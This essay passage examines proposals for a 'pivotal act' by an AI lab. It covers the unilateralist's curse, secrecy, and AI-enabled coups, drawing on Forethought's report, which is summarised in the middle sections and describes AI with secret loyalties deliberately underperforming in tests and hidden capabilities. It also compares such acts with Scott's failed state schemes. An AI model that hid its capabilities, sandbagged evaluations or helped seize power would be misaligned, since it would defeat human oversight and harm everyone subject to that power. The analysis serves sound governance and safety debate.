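### What a well-meaning team could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position lower their readiness to act until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can do this by sharing information, but they can also do it without communicating. Each team asks what it would believe if it learned that its own estimate of the act's value was the highest of all, and acts only if the act still looks good. In one version of their model, where the typical error and the typical spread of true values are both 1 unit, a lone agent should act on any estimate above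 zero. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to 1. Even a secretive team could follow this rule, but it would have to guess how many others could act, and it will guess badly if they are secretive too.

Agents can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to the group, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote works well. In the example with five teams, three or more would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent. The paper notes, however, that if only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the act a bad idea and therefore never acquired the means. This would seriously distort a vote among companies with AGI, which would leave out the people who thought AGI too dangerous to build, as well as the billions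 of others whom the act affects.

Deferring to the law helps less where no international law applies, because each country's law may allow something different, and the most permissive country then decides for all. The curse also applies when every party has a veto, since one mistaken party can then block a good agreement. If a halt to AI development needed the consent of five governments, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the agreement would fail 41 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore an argument against letting one party decide alone, whether to act or to block.

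Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might be worse off if people had always followed their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. But the mavericks' successes may be easier to remember than their failures. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes the concession by Bostrom and colleagues central to its case that people should not suppress unilateral action.

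Ellsberg is an awkward precedent for a pivotal act, though, because he acted alone to put a question before the public, which let more people respond to it. A secret strike on every AI project would settle a question before the public heard of it. The cases of dissidents and inventors may well show that acting without permission is often good, but in most of them other people could still argue back afterwards.

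### Reasons for secrecy

Acting alone does not require secrecy, and supporters of pivotal acts have discussed the idea openly for years. But a particular team would have reasons to keep its plan secret. If Critch is right about fear among rivals, announcing the plan would encourage them to race harder, hide their hardware or strike first. Publishing the team's research might also help others build dangerous AI.

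The second reason led MIRI to make most of its work "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and nobody could predict where the answers would lead.

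Soares considered whether the theory of alignment would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a method of calculation that keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more reliable but does not make computers faster. If alignment theory were like that, MIRI ought to spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. If alignment theory were like that, publishing it might bring dangerous AI closer. Since it can take years to find out which kind of idea one has, he favoured long delays before publication.

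He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them develop an idea first and consider publication later. MIRI was also in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. He doubted that many outsiders were learning much from the explanations. Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

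Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits, and for donors to know whether the work deserved their money. Researchers elsewhere would get less help from MIRI and give it less criticism. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He expected to offset some of the damage to recruitment and accept most of the remaining harm. He added that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. Two years later he judged the research largely a failure, though that alone does not show whether secrecy had helped or hurt it.

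MIRI's policy is a mild case, because the institute was open about keeping secrets and had no powerful AI to misuse. A team that concealed a plan against its rivals would face the problems Soares described and some more serious ones. It could not ask its rivals how close they were to AGI or what precautions they were taking, although its decision to act would depend on the answers. If it was wrong about them, as Rotblat was about Germany, nobody who knew better could correct it. The secret would also be hard to keep over years of hiring and departures, and rivals who discovered it would trust the team less than if it had been open from the start.

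### Telling a rescue from a seizure of power

A team that successfully stopped all other AI projects would have the only powerful AI in the world. Until then, it would have acted the same way whether it intended to give up that power afterwards or keep it. Outsiders could rely only on what the team had told them about its intentions, and a team that had worked in secret would have told them nothing.

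*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Richard Ngo, 2024) gives a reason to expect outsiders to assume the worst. Ngo, then at OpenAI but writing in a personal capacity, calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He applies the term to people who work on AI safety, citing their efforts to raise money, gain influence in governments and companies, place like-minded people in jobs, shape the values of AI systems, and keep research and models from the public. He isn't accusing them of selfishness, and he grants that achieving anything takes some power. But he thinks they seek it more than most advocacy groups do, because they reason from consequences, feel that time is short, doubt that the rest of the world will act in time, and concentrate on elites.

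Ngo argues that people defend themselves against this behaviour by looking at what a proposal would do to the balance of power and discounting the reasons given for it, which is sensible when so many reasons are excuses. His examples are public criticism of companies that withheld their models, hostile journalism about the funding and motives of AI safety groups, and the rise of the open-source AI movement. Keeping a model private already provokes suspicion, so a secret plan to disable everyone else's models would provoke far more.

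He recommends that people concerned about AI work to inform the public and keep power dispersed, and that they care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also warns that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome are drawn into controlling others, because others might be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. Their attempts at control cause a backlash, which makes them more worried, so they seek more control. Much of the argument for a pivotal act follows this pattern, since it starts from the premise that any remaining project might ruin everything.

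A commenter who later reviewed the post gave it a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute its factual statements but thought that Ngo had badly underestimated political polarisation. The reviewer argued that any issue American voters care about now divides them by party, and that without electoral reform AI safety will too, however cooperatively its advocates behave, because the public attention they need to get laws passed will polarise the issue. This is a serious objection to Ngo's advice, because openness may not earn the trust he hopes for. But it does little to support a secret plan, because a public already divided over AI would be even less likely to believe that a company had disabled its competitors for everyone's good.

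Public suspicion might still be mistaken in a particular case, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to think it would be justified. The report examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Applying it to pivotal acts is an inference, but much of it fits. The report starts by observing that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses human experts could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, which later generations of systems would inherit. Or they could keep for themselves the AI best at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

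A Task AGI that follows its operators' orders is close to the obedient workforce that Forethought fears, and a team with the only such system would also have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Forethought mentions that a leading developer could extend its lead by sabotaging rival projects. The report also explains how a team could hide its AI's capabilities. In April 2025, according to Forethought, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Once AI does the research, few humans need to know about it, and an AI with secret loyalties could deliberately do badly in tests. Building an army has always been visible because it takes many people and a long time, but AI systems that design and manufacture weapons without human help could build one quickly and in secret.

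In one of the report's invented scenarios, a leader has motives that a supporter of pivotal acts might recognise. Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US project to build superintelligence and comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. To prevent this, he has his AI make all later systems secretly loyal to him. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state, promising a more rational form of government. The scenario is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that a leader who sincerely fears what others will do may still stage a coup.

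A coup attempt might also fail in a way that benefits nobody, including the plotters. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the seizure and cannot easily have other people oversee it. If the AI is secretly misaligned, this is its best opportunity. A small, secretive team would have the same weakness, because excluding people leaves fewer to check the AI.

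Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law, require several people to approve dangerous uses, keep records of what insiders ask for, and tell outsiders what their systems can do. A company that followed this advice could hardly carry out a pivotal act of the kind Critch describes, because its AI would refuse to hack into a competitor. Supporters of the act would consider that a drawback, and a large one if they are right about the danger. Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to seize power only if a clear chance comes their way, so it aims to prevent such chances from arising. Under Alexander's norm, by contrast, good people would take such a chance if they stumbled on it, and they would judge for themselves whether they were good.

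Forethought proposes sharing dangerous information with some people without publishing it. It would not release military or hacking abilities to everyone, since terrorists and hostile states could use them. But it strongly opposes leaving them with a single actor, and wants several government bodies, independent auditors, many employees and legislators from all major parties to know what a project can do. It accepts that a single central project might reduce racing and improve security, but would allow one only if other risks made it necessary. Limited sharing addresses MIRI's worry about research that could help others build dangerous AI. It would be much less useful to a team that wanted to surprise its rivals, because a plan known to auditors and opposition politicians would not stay hidden for long.

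## How far a pivotal act matches Scott's failed schemes

Few people have called pivotal acts high modernist in print, and those who came closest were arguing about novels. Richard Ngo started that argument on LessWrong when he observed that in fiction by and for rationalists, the online community that produced much of the early work on AI safety, the hero usually wins by gaining the power to design a new world order from scratch. He called this "a very High Modernist mindset". To the defence that these heroes live in worlds so bad that seizing power is right, Ngo replied that the writers chose those worlds, largely because they wanted to write about heroes taking over. He said he would find it just as ominous if a group of nineteenth-century Marxist novels all ended in a communist revolution.

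A story's plot is weak evidence of what its writers plan to do, and one participant thought Ngo had cause and effect the wrong way round. On this view, the writers expect a few giant armies of superintelligent AIs to transform the planet, so they write about that, and they give their stories happy endings because most fiction has them. Ngo replied that popular films go out of their way to avoid this particular ending. In the Avengers series, which he admitted he hadn't watched, the heroes get a gauntlet that confers godlike power, use it to undo the villain's damage, and then destroy it.

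Another commenter in the thread made the connection to AI, recalling that MIRI's actual plan had been to "take over the world for good reasons", under names such as "pivotal act". This is a harsh summary of what MIRI published. In its 2017 statement, MIRI called for an AI limited to a few tasks and left the choice of a long-run future to humanity. But the remark plainly states the charge that a pivotal act is a seizure of power by people who are sure of their reasons.

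Ngo also objected more generally that the heroes of these novels treat improving the world as a matter of selection. They want to solve every problem at once by picking the best possible world, but they need absolute power to do so. Other people treat it as a matter of control, and keep nudging the world in a better direction. Ngo thinks nudging is less satisfying to a systematic mind but works better in a world full of other people trying to influence it. His approach resembles that of the engineers in Scott's book, who build one dam and watch the water before they build the next.

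When the thread moved from fiction to government, one participant thought it shameful that people who aim to optimise the world take so little interest in how most others live, and said that anyone who wants to rule well should at least know what life is like for their subjects. Someone replied that this was "still totally High Modernist". On this view, ruling well means trying to rule less, by sharing power and giving some of it up, as presidents do when they leave after a second term. That goes beyond Scott's complaint about ignored métis, because even a planner who knew every village intimately would fail this test if no village could refuse the plan.

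Sharing power has its own difficulties. The participant who wanted rulers to know their subjects also warned that many ways of consulting everyone end up giving special interests a veto. Another person, who wanted everyone with a stake in genetic technology to join the debate as equals, admitted having no satisfactory theory of how much weight each should get. The same person said the high-modernist attitude takes hold when someone sees other people doing a job badly and getting in the way, and concludes "I should just be in charge" rather than that a different group should work out how to do it better. The example was bioethics, but *AGI Ruin* reasons in a similar way from the carelessness of other AI projects.

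In a long digression about Superman, Ngo set no limits in principle on what a sufficiently virtuous Superman might do, including overthrowing the government of China. But he asked how Superman could know that he was virtuous enough, since people who are not virtuous enough are prone to deceive themselves. A Superman who thinks he is wise about politics should test this by trying to bring about change without violence, and if he says his plan is too obviously good to need the test, people should start to worry. A team planning a pivotal act could take the same test by trying to persuade governments first. MIRI's campaign for an international halt is in effect such a test, although MIRI did not begin it for that purpose.

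### One strong intervention or many weak ones

The commenter who compared AI safety with running a nuclear power station, and who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", came closer to Scott's argument than most of Ngo's thread did, though without mentioning him. Part of the complaint was that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him simplify by dividing AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak for one. That division leads to others, such as treating tools for looking inside an AI as helpful with weak systems and useless with strong ones. In the end, they treat only a few things as matters of degree and sort everything else into categories. This resembles what Scott describes, though the comparison is an inference. A land register also sorts a continuous and untidy reality into a few categories, and its users then find it hard to see anything else.

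The commenter would look for forces that already pull in a good direction, or could be made to, rather than search for a pivotal act. Examples include profit, the culture among engineers, or a useful piece of mathematics. Developers may find that aligned systems perform better and so pursue parts of alignment for commercial reasons, though the commenter did not claim this would be enough. The world might then turn away from disaster gradually, without any event that people recognised as decisive at the time. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

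The reply insisted that AGI has no precedent, and it also defended tidy plans. It argued that people who stay vague feel more hopeful because they never have to lay out a sequence of steps and face the trade-offs.

The lack of precedent strengthens Scott's case for small steps, since planners can foresee even less than usual. But his advice assumes that a wrong step is survivable, as it is when engineers misplace a dam. Supporters of pivotal acts believe that the first serious mistake with AGI will kill everybody. If they are right, developers can't rely on building an AGI and watching what happens.

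*Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* partly agrees with the critics. It argues that preventing a misaligned AGI means keeping the world in a state where none can arise, which requires a great deal of control. It criticizes people who call such control terrible but put their hopes in regulation, since a successful regulator would need it too. But no single body has to hold the control. If someone wrote an article so clear and so widely read that nobody who had read it could build a misaligned AI by accident, the control would be spread across the minds of its readers. This would count as a pivotal act, and Scott would presumably not object to it, since readers are free to put the article down.

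A commenter on the essay objected that calling the reduction of risk a single "act" makes it sound "authoritarian, crazy, fantastical" to people in real politics, when people and AIs of varying ability might reduce the risk in many steps over months or longer. The essay's author replied that any series of steps becomes a single action once somebody names it, and that a pivotal act need not be sudden. This is right as a matter of definition, but the term then covers two very different approaches. A team could carry out its own plan, or many parties could take steps that each of them can refuse or revise. The second approach is close to what Critch wants in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he accepts the need for a decisive change and objects only to getting all of it from a single agent. The charge of high modernism applies to the first, especially when the plan is a preventive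 act such as disabling every rival's hardware.

A critic could press that charge in Scott's terms by saying that a few people with a technical theory conclude that everyone else is about to make a fatal mistake. They reduce many companies, governments and motives to one quantity, the chance that humanity survives, and judge every action by it. Since their theory allows only one adequate kind of remedy, they treat objections as failures to understand the theory. The critic would add that the remedy requires a power nobody can resist, and that they use the lack of time to excuse not asking permission. This argument is an inference from Scott's account of planners and from what Yudkowsky and Bensinger wrote, since few published texts make it at this length. Its strength depends on what went wrong in Scott's cases.

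### Tanzania's villages, 1973–76

Tanzania is a fair test because its planners were neither stupid nor especially cruel. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted to bring schools, clinics and clean water to a rural population that was mostly scattered. Many farmers moved their fields when the soil was exhausted, and many herders moved with their animals. The government had too little money to build a school for every few households. From 1962 Nyerere argued that people would have to live in villages, and in 1967 he made *ujamaa*, or familyhood, the basis of national policy. People would voluntarily form villages, farm partly in common and share the proceeds, and he warned officials against using force.

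Some people had already formed communal villages without being told to. In the remote south-west, the Ruvuma Development Association linked about fifteen that ran their own affairs. The ruling party dissolved the association in 1969 because it wanted to direct such villages itself. Elsewhere, few farmers volunteered. Late in 1973, Nyerere made living in villages compulsory and gave the country until the end of 1976 to comply.

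According to Scott, the campaign moved at least five million of the country's roughly fifteen million people, and was by most accounts the largest forced resettlement in independent Africa up to that time. Officials and militiamen loaded families and their belongings onto lorries. In many places they burned or knocked down the old houses so that nobody could go back. They often laid out the new villages in straight rows along main roads, where officials could reach and count the inhabitants, and paid much less attention to soil and water. Many families now lived a long walk from land worth farming.

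The farmers had known which of their old fields flooded and which held water in a dry year, and much of this knowledge was useless elsewhere. Many had planted several crops in one field, which spread the risk of a bad season, but agricultural officers preferred single crops in neat blocks that they could inspect. Crowding people together used up the nearby firewood and pasture. Harvests fell, and between 1973 and 1975 the government had to import large amounts of food. Nyerere remarked that the 1.2 billion shillings spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

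Villagisation was not the only cause. A severe drought struck in 1973 and 1974, when the campaign had barely begun in some regions, and the price of imported oil rose steeply at about the same time. The new villages brought schools and clinics to many people who had never had them. But the disruption made a bad period worse, and the communal farming the villages were meant to make possible achieved little. People worked the common plots carelessly and saved their effort for their own. Others hid from the lorries, or drifted back to their old land when officials lost interest. Scott thinks this resistance and a government weaker and less ruthless than Stalin's explain why Tanzania suffered much less than the Soviet Union, where collectivisation led to a famine that killed millions.

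Nyerere sincerely tried persuasion first, but he turned to force when too few people agreed and he felt the country could wait no longer. A team with powerful AI might also turn to force if it first hoped to persuade its rivals to stop and then saw its lead running out.

### The elements and traits side by side

The table below compares Scott's cases with the proposals for pivotal acts, using his four elements and the three traits that critics see in pivotal acts. The last column is entirely inference, since neither Scott nor the supporters of pivotal acts wrote about the other.

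| Element or trait | What Scott's cases show | What the proposals say | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering of society | Officials gathered scattered farmers where they could count and reach them | The AI must find dangerous hardware or projects, but needs no picture of how people live | Partial |
| High-modernist ideology | Planners believed that science gave them the right design for farms and villages | One technical judgement decides what must stop; MIRI leaves the design of the future to humanity | Partial |
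| Authoritarian state | A one-party government used militia and lorries | The AI supplies the force, so the team may not need a state | Close in function |
| Civil society too weak to resist | The party had dissolved the Ruvuma association, though farmers could still drift away | Nobody outside the team could stop an AI as capable as the one supposed | Close |
| Secrecy | Governments announced their schemes and urged people to join | Supporters discuss the idea openly, but a team would have reasons to hide its own plan | Weak |
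| Acting alone | One government decided, and thousands of officials carried it out | One small team decides and needs few others | Partial |
| Technical confidence | Planners trusted designs that nobody had tried at that scale | Yudkowsky is confident about the danger and doubtful that anyone can align an AI | Mixed |

Participants in Ngo's thread criticized a state of mind, but pivotal acts match Scott's schemes more closely on power. In Tanzania, even people without a meaningful vote kept some leverage because the scheme needed them to farm. When they farmed badly or left, they gradually weakened the plan. A pivotal act needs no work from anyone outside the team, so outsiders could not weaken it by working slowly. Scott's fourth element, a civil society unable to resist, would then hold everywhere, even in countries with strong courts and a free press, because those institutions could not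 act in time.

The plan also has the advantage of not depending on other people's labour. Russell Hardin, a political scientist who reviewed Scott's book in 2001, thought collectivisation failed because of bad incentives rather than planners' neglect of local knowledge. On a collective farm, someone who works harder gets little more for it. If Hardin is right, a scheme that needs no one else's labour avoids one of the most common ways grand plans fail. In Tanzania, his explanation accounts for the neglect of the common plots at least as well as Scott's does, but Scott's better accounts for the poor siting of villages, since no incentive would have made dry soil fertile.

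Yudkowsky has little "technical confidence" if the term means faith in his own engineers. High modernists were optimistic about what they could build, while *AGI Ruin* is mostly a list of reasons why building an aligned AI will probably fail. But he is confident in his diagnosis that everyone will die unless somebody acts, and that no weak action will be enough. Scott's planners were just as sure that scattered farmers were backward, and this did more harm than their faith in tractors because it gave them a reason not to ask the farmers anything. A team that went ahead with a pivotal act would also have to trust its AI at that moment, however pessimistic its founders had been.

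The same combination of doubt and confidence appears in views about who should hold the power. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* says in the discussion that there are fewer than ten people its author would be really confident in uploading into a computer, since an upload could gain enormous power. This is reasonable caution about human nature, but it also assumes that somebody can identify the few people fit to decide for everyone else.

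### Whether secrecy belongs in the comparison

Secrecy is the trait that Scott's cases support least, though critics readily mention it. A critic who calls pivotal acts high modernist because they would be secret has the history wrong. Scott's planners were proud of their schemes. Brazil's government invited the world to admire Brasília, its new capital, and Nyerere explained the villages in speeches and pamphlets for more than ten years before he forced anyone into one. Such schemes had to be public because they required millions of people to change how they lived.

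Secrecy stops people from resisting or correcting a plan, and Scott's cases had the same effect. Tanzania carried out its plan openly, but openness helps only if people can object and their objections can change the plan. Anybody could see that a village stood on poor land, and many farmers said so. But an official who had to report how many people he had moved by a certain date gained nothing by passing the complaint on.

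So publishing the plan for a pivotal act would not by itself answer the charge. Suppose a team announced that it would disable all rival hardware next year, invited comments, and then carried out the plan unchanged. The team would have been as open as Nyerere and as hard to stop. A secret plan that ten independent bodies had examined, each with the power to cancel it, would be further from Scott's pattern than this public one. Secrecy still makes things worse in most realistic cases, because a team that hides its plan from rivals will also hide it from people who could have found mistakes in it.

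Scott's schemes were public and slow, so they left a record that later governments could learn from. A team that prepared in secret and acted once would leave much less of a record, and if the act went wrong in the way Yudkowsky fears, nobody would be alive to learn from it.

### Forbidding one thing

Supporters can argue that the comparison fails at a more basic level, because Nyerere's government told people where to live, what to plant and whom to work with, whereas a preventive act would forbid only one thing. People could keep their villages, religions and markets. Since the planner has no design for daily life, they could also go on using the local knowledge that makes it work. This strong reply is the main reason the first two rows of the table are marked partial.

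The match is stronger when the forbidden thing is more widely used. Most people would not notice a ban on one rare kind of machine. GPUs, however, also render video games, run weather models and help process medical scans, so an AI that destroyed them all would affect hospitals and people playing games at home, who had nothing to do with AGI. Hospital technicians would know which chips kept a patient alive, but they would not be on the team, so Scott's argument about métis applies here after all. An act that stopped only the few projects able to build a dangerous system would do much less damage, but the team would need much better information about who they were. A commenter on *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* added that people would make more GPUs, so the AI would have to keep destroying them and somehow deal with everyone who objected.

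A narrow aim can also have wide effects when nobody understands what the target was doing. In 1958 the Chinese government set out to get rid of sparrows because they ate grain. It mobilised the public to bang pots and tear down nests, which killed enormous numbers of birds. Sparrows also eat insects, so crop pests multiplied, and by 1960 the government had replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests to eliminate. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, which caused a catastrophic famine for many other reasons too, so the loss of the sparrows explains only part of the famine. Still, the campaign was a plan to remove one thing and leave the rest alone, and it came from exactly the kind of government Scott describes.

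Whether AI development resembles sparrows in this respect is debatable. Nobody yet depends on systems that do not exist, so a ban on building *more* powerful AI would take away profits and hoped-for benefits, but nothing that people already rely on. This favours an act that blocks new projects over one that destroys existing machines. The "burn all GPUs" example, which Yudkowsky never offered as a plan, would do both.

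### Did Scott choose the failures?

The subtitle of Scott's book is "how certain schemes to improve the human condition have failed", and every main case in it is a failure. In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin complained that the evidence was selective, with "only minimal attempts to weigh disconfirming evidence", and that an author free to draw on any country and century will always find cases that fit.

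Scott says that all four elements are *necessary* for a full-fledged disaster. We can roughly test that by checking whether each disaster in his book had all four, but studying only disasters cannot show how often schemes with all four elements fail. Suppose, for illustration, that twentieth-century states launched 200 such schemes, of which 20 ended in disaster and 180 did some good or achieved little. A book about the 20 would read just like Scott's, but a new scheme of the same type would have a nine in ten chance of avoiding disaster. Critics of pivotal acts need evidence of the failure rate to argue that an act resembling Scott's schemes would probably fail, and his book does not provide it.

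Only two of Scott's four elements are clearly present in a pivotal act, but its defenders can't conclude from this that it would be safe, even if all four were necessary for the disasters he explained. Those disasters were famines, failed farms and dreary cities. An AI that turned on its makers could kill everybody without any of the four elements.

The economist Paul Seabright, who also reviewed the book in 1999, thought Scott had fallen for a habit of storytelling. People dislike stories in which textbook knowledge succeeds, he thought, but forget that dislike as soon as their child falls ill or they have to board an aeroplane. His example was Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple with no experience of wine-making who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s. Two professors, the leading academic experts on wine-making and vineyard geology, told them that the land had a theoretically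 ideal microclimate and that careful work by the textbook could produce a wine to rival the great growths of Bordeaux. The couple believed them. Seabright says nobody expects the story to end well when he starts telling it, but a French guide called the 1978 vintage the Château Lafite of the Languedoc, and by the time of the review a bottle of the 1986 sold for £65.

Seabright thought Scott's book told two kinds of story as if they were one. The one he found compelling was that planners failed because they were fixated on things that *look* simple and orderly, such as the rows of houses along Tanzania's roads. This version of Scott's argument hardly applies to pivotal acts, because a team that wanted to stop other AI projects would have no reason to care whether the result looked orderly.

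Seabright picked his case too, and one vineyard proves as little as one failed village. The vineyard also differs from a pivotal act in ways that help explain its success. The professors' textbooks drew on generations of other winemakers' successes and failures, much as engineers have made aeroplanes safe by studying a great many crashes. If the experts had been wrong, the only harm would have been some lost money for the Guiberts. Seabright shows that systematic knowledge deserves trust when it has survived a long run of failures, but nobody has yet been able to learn from a failed pivotal act.

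Another reviewer, Ulf Zimmermann, pointed out that many of the projects Scott describes replaced social orders that were even worse, as Scott acknowledged. A fair judgement of a scheme has to compare it with what would have happened otherwise, and a supporter of pivotal acts would make this point first.

### Smallpox

A better test of Scott's argument would be a large scheme that experts planned from above and worked. The eradication of smallpox is among the largest, and Scott allows that vaccination may need a central state. Like a preventive act, it aimed to remove one deadly threat from the whole world and leave the rest of life as it was.

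The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and the member states adopted the goal the following year. Little happened until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified programme. The disease was then still circulating in some thirty countries, infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million of them. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

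In 1967 the WHO planned to eradicate smallpox by vaccinating at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country, but a different method succeeded. Late in 1966, the American doctor William Foege had faced an outbreak in eastern Nigeria with too little vaccine. He vaccinated the people around each case with what he had, and the outbreak stopped. Programme staff gradually adopted this method elsewhere. It worked in crowded parts of India where mass vaccination had reached most people but failed to end transmission. The method depended on local knowledge. Searchers went to markets and schools with a picture of a child with smallpox, asked who had seen anything like it, and later offered rewards for reports of new cases.

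Scott's critics could fairly cite this as a planned, scientific, worldwide success. But the staff also worked the way Scott recommends, taking a step, seeing what happened, and changing the next one. The WHO had no army and had to work through national governments, any of which could turn its advisers away. Its earlier campaign against malaria, launched in 1955, was more rigid and relied heavily on spraying houses with DDT on a standard timetable. Mosquitoes became resistant, the money ran short, and in 1969 the WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication. Rigid planning was not the whole reason for the failure, because malaria is harder to eliminate, but the WHO had equally good intentions and the same kind of experts in both campaigns.

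The smallpox campaign used force as well as consent. The historian Paul Greenough has described how, in the final stage in South Asia between 1973 and 1975, vaccinators surrounded villages, broke into houses at night and held people down. Some of the doctors involved thought this was justified because the disease was close to eradication. Nobody knows for certain whether they could have eradicated it without coercion.

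The smallpox campaign shows that worldwide scale, expert leadership, an irreversible aim and some coercion are not enough to produce one of Scott's disasters. The campaign's staff could find out that their first plan was wrong and try another, which a single secret act would not allow. To do this, they needed thirteen years and a disease in which each mistake led to a local outbreak. Supporters of pivotal acts can answer that they would gladly work the same way if AI allowed it.

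They also have a good reply about consent, which is that hardly anyone wanted to keep smallpox. No company made money from it, and a country that got rid of it early lost nothing to its neighbours. Powerful AI has eager builders and customers, and a government that stops building it may fear that another will get ahead. Even with smallpox, public agreement did not guarantee good faith. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, the Soviet Union was producing the virus as a weapon, although it had proposed eradication and donated vaccine for it. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post.

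## Whether disabling hardware once would be enough

The Canadian researchers could rebuild a poxvirus because knowledge of how to make such viruses survived the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Knowledge of how to make chips would likewise survive an AI disabling every GPU. The engineers who design chips, the companies that want them and the governments that protect those companies would also remain, and many of them would be furious. Supporters defend the act as a stopgap that provides time and then returns control of the future to humanity, so its success depends heavily on what happens in the following months.

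### Seizure and rebuilding

In online discussions of *AGI Ruin* and related posts, several critics thought that burning GPUs would be too weak. One expected people to call it an extreme act of terrorism, put the team in prison, build new GPUs and carry on as before. Work on AI safety would probably become taboo. Another asked Yudkowsky whether he imagined a major government backing the team. If not, the nearest authority would arrest the team, confiscate the AI and force them to use it for something else. That would be worse than people rebuilding the GPUs, because the government would then own the only powerful AI left.

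Most of the damage would fall on the United States. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 per cent in China. Several of the companies best placed to attempt the act are also American, so the government with the greatest losses could arrest the team.

These critics concluded that the team would have to defeat or replace governments. One thought it would have to escalate a conflict with every major military power and win. Another wrote that any act that deserved to be called pivotal would require the team to become "an AGI-powered world government".

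Defenders reply that an act which lets people rebuild is not pivotal. Yudkowsky's fuller description covers every cluster of more than four GPUs, the prevention of new ones, and the reaction of governments and interest groups, including any that build hidden factories. One defender imagined Iceland carrying out the act. Iceland would have to keep its AI project from being bombed and go on destroying new GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next, which the defender called much harder than making all GPUs stop working for a year. If somebody bombed the servers or kidnapped the researchers, the attempt would fail and the world would be back where it started.

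This reply amounts to agreeing with the complaint. A pivotal act has lasting effects by definition, but the definition doesn't tell anyone how to produce them. The hard part becomes the years of enforcement after the act, and enforcement looks much more like government than the act does. Somebody has to find the hidden factories, overrule the states that built them, and decide what counts as a GPU. When one participant suggested long-lived machines that would destroy GPUs and do nothing else, a critic expected people to find ways round whatever definition the machines used. An enforcer who can revise the definition avoids that problem, but is then making law for the whole world.

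### Ways to avoid a war

Defenders have suggested several ways a team could survive after carrying out its plan, and one is to leave Earth. One defender suggested that the team could use its AI to build a rocket and a Moon base with ten years of supplies, and then melt the GPUs on Earth. The defender admitted that this was probably more than the team needed to be safe, but offered it as proof that the engineering was far simpler than aligning an AI with everything people value. A critic replied that an AI defending the team against commandos and missiles would have to understand people well, an ability cautious designers would like to leave out. The defender thought the AI wouldn't need that ability if the team was far enough away.

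Governments might also give in. The same defender found it plausible that the whole world "would roll over" for at least ten years after an overwhelming display of force, and said that world powers had sometimes been surprisingly passive, but gave no examples. The defender also said a plan that didn't rely on this would be much better. If governments did give in for ten years, the group would be keeping them obedient by threat, and so would be ruling them in at least one respect.

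A seemingly gentler plan is for an AI to run propaganda so effective that no government ever becomes hostile. The critic who spoke of a world government thought this plan would also amount to one, and Critch counts machine-written media campaigns as force. Nobody would be hurt, but governments that agreed because an AI had worn down their citizens' resistance would not have consented in the ordinary sense.

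The most conventional proposal is for a state to back the team. Yudkowsky could imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. His questioner doubted that so small a country could keep the AI, because it would have helped destroy a lot of other people's valuable property and larger governments would be tempted to take both the AI and the team. Someone answered that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects. That is probably true, but the team's safety would then depend on being able to destroy anything. Yudkowsky himself thought that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could melt other things, or credibly threaten to, without much extra difficulty. The team might intend to forbid only one kind of hardware, but other governments would have to trust that this was all it intended.

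In this exchange, Yudkowsky conceded that he did not see how anybody would get into such a position in anything like the present world, even with alignment solved. He did not expect the owners or local governments of any leading laboratory to go along knowingly with a pivotal act. He called the political problem less impossible than the technical one, but did not know how to solve it. The questioner worried that somebody might solve alignment by a miracle and then fail anyway because nobody had worked on the politics.

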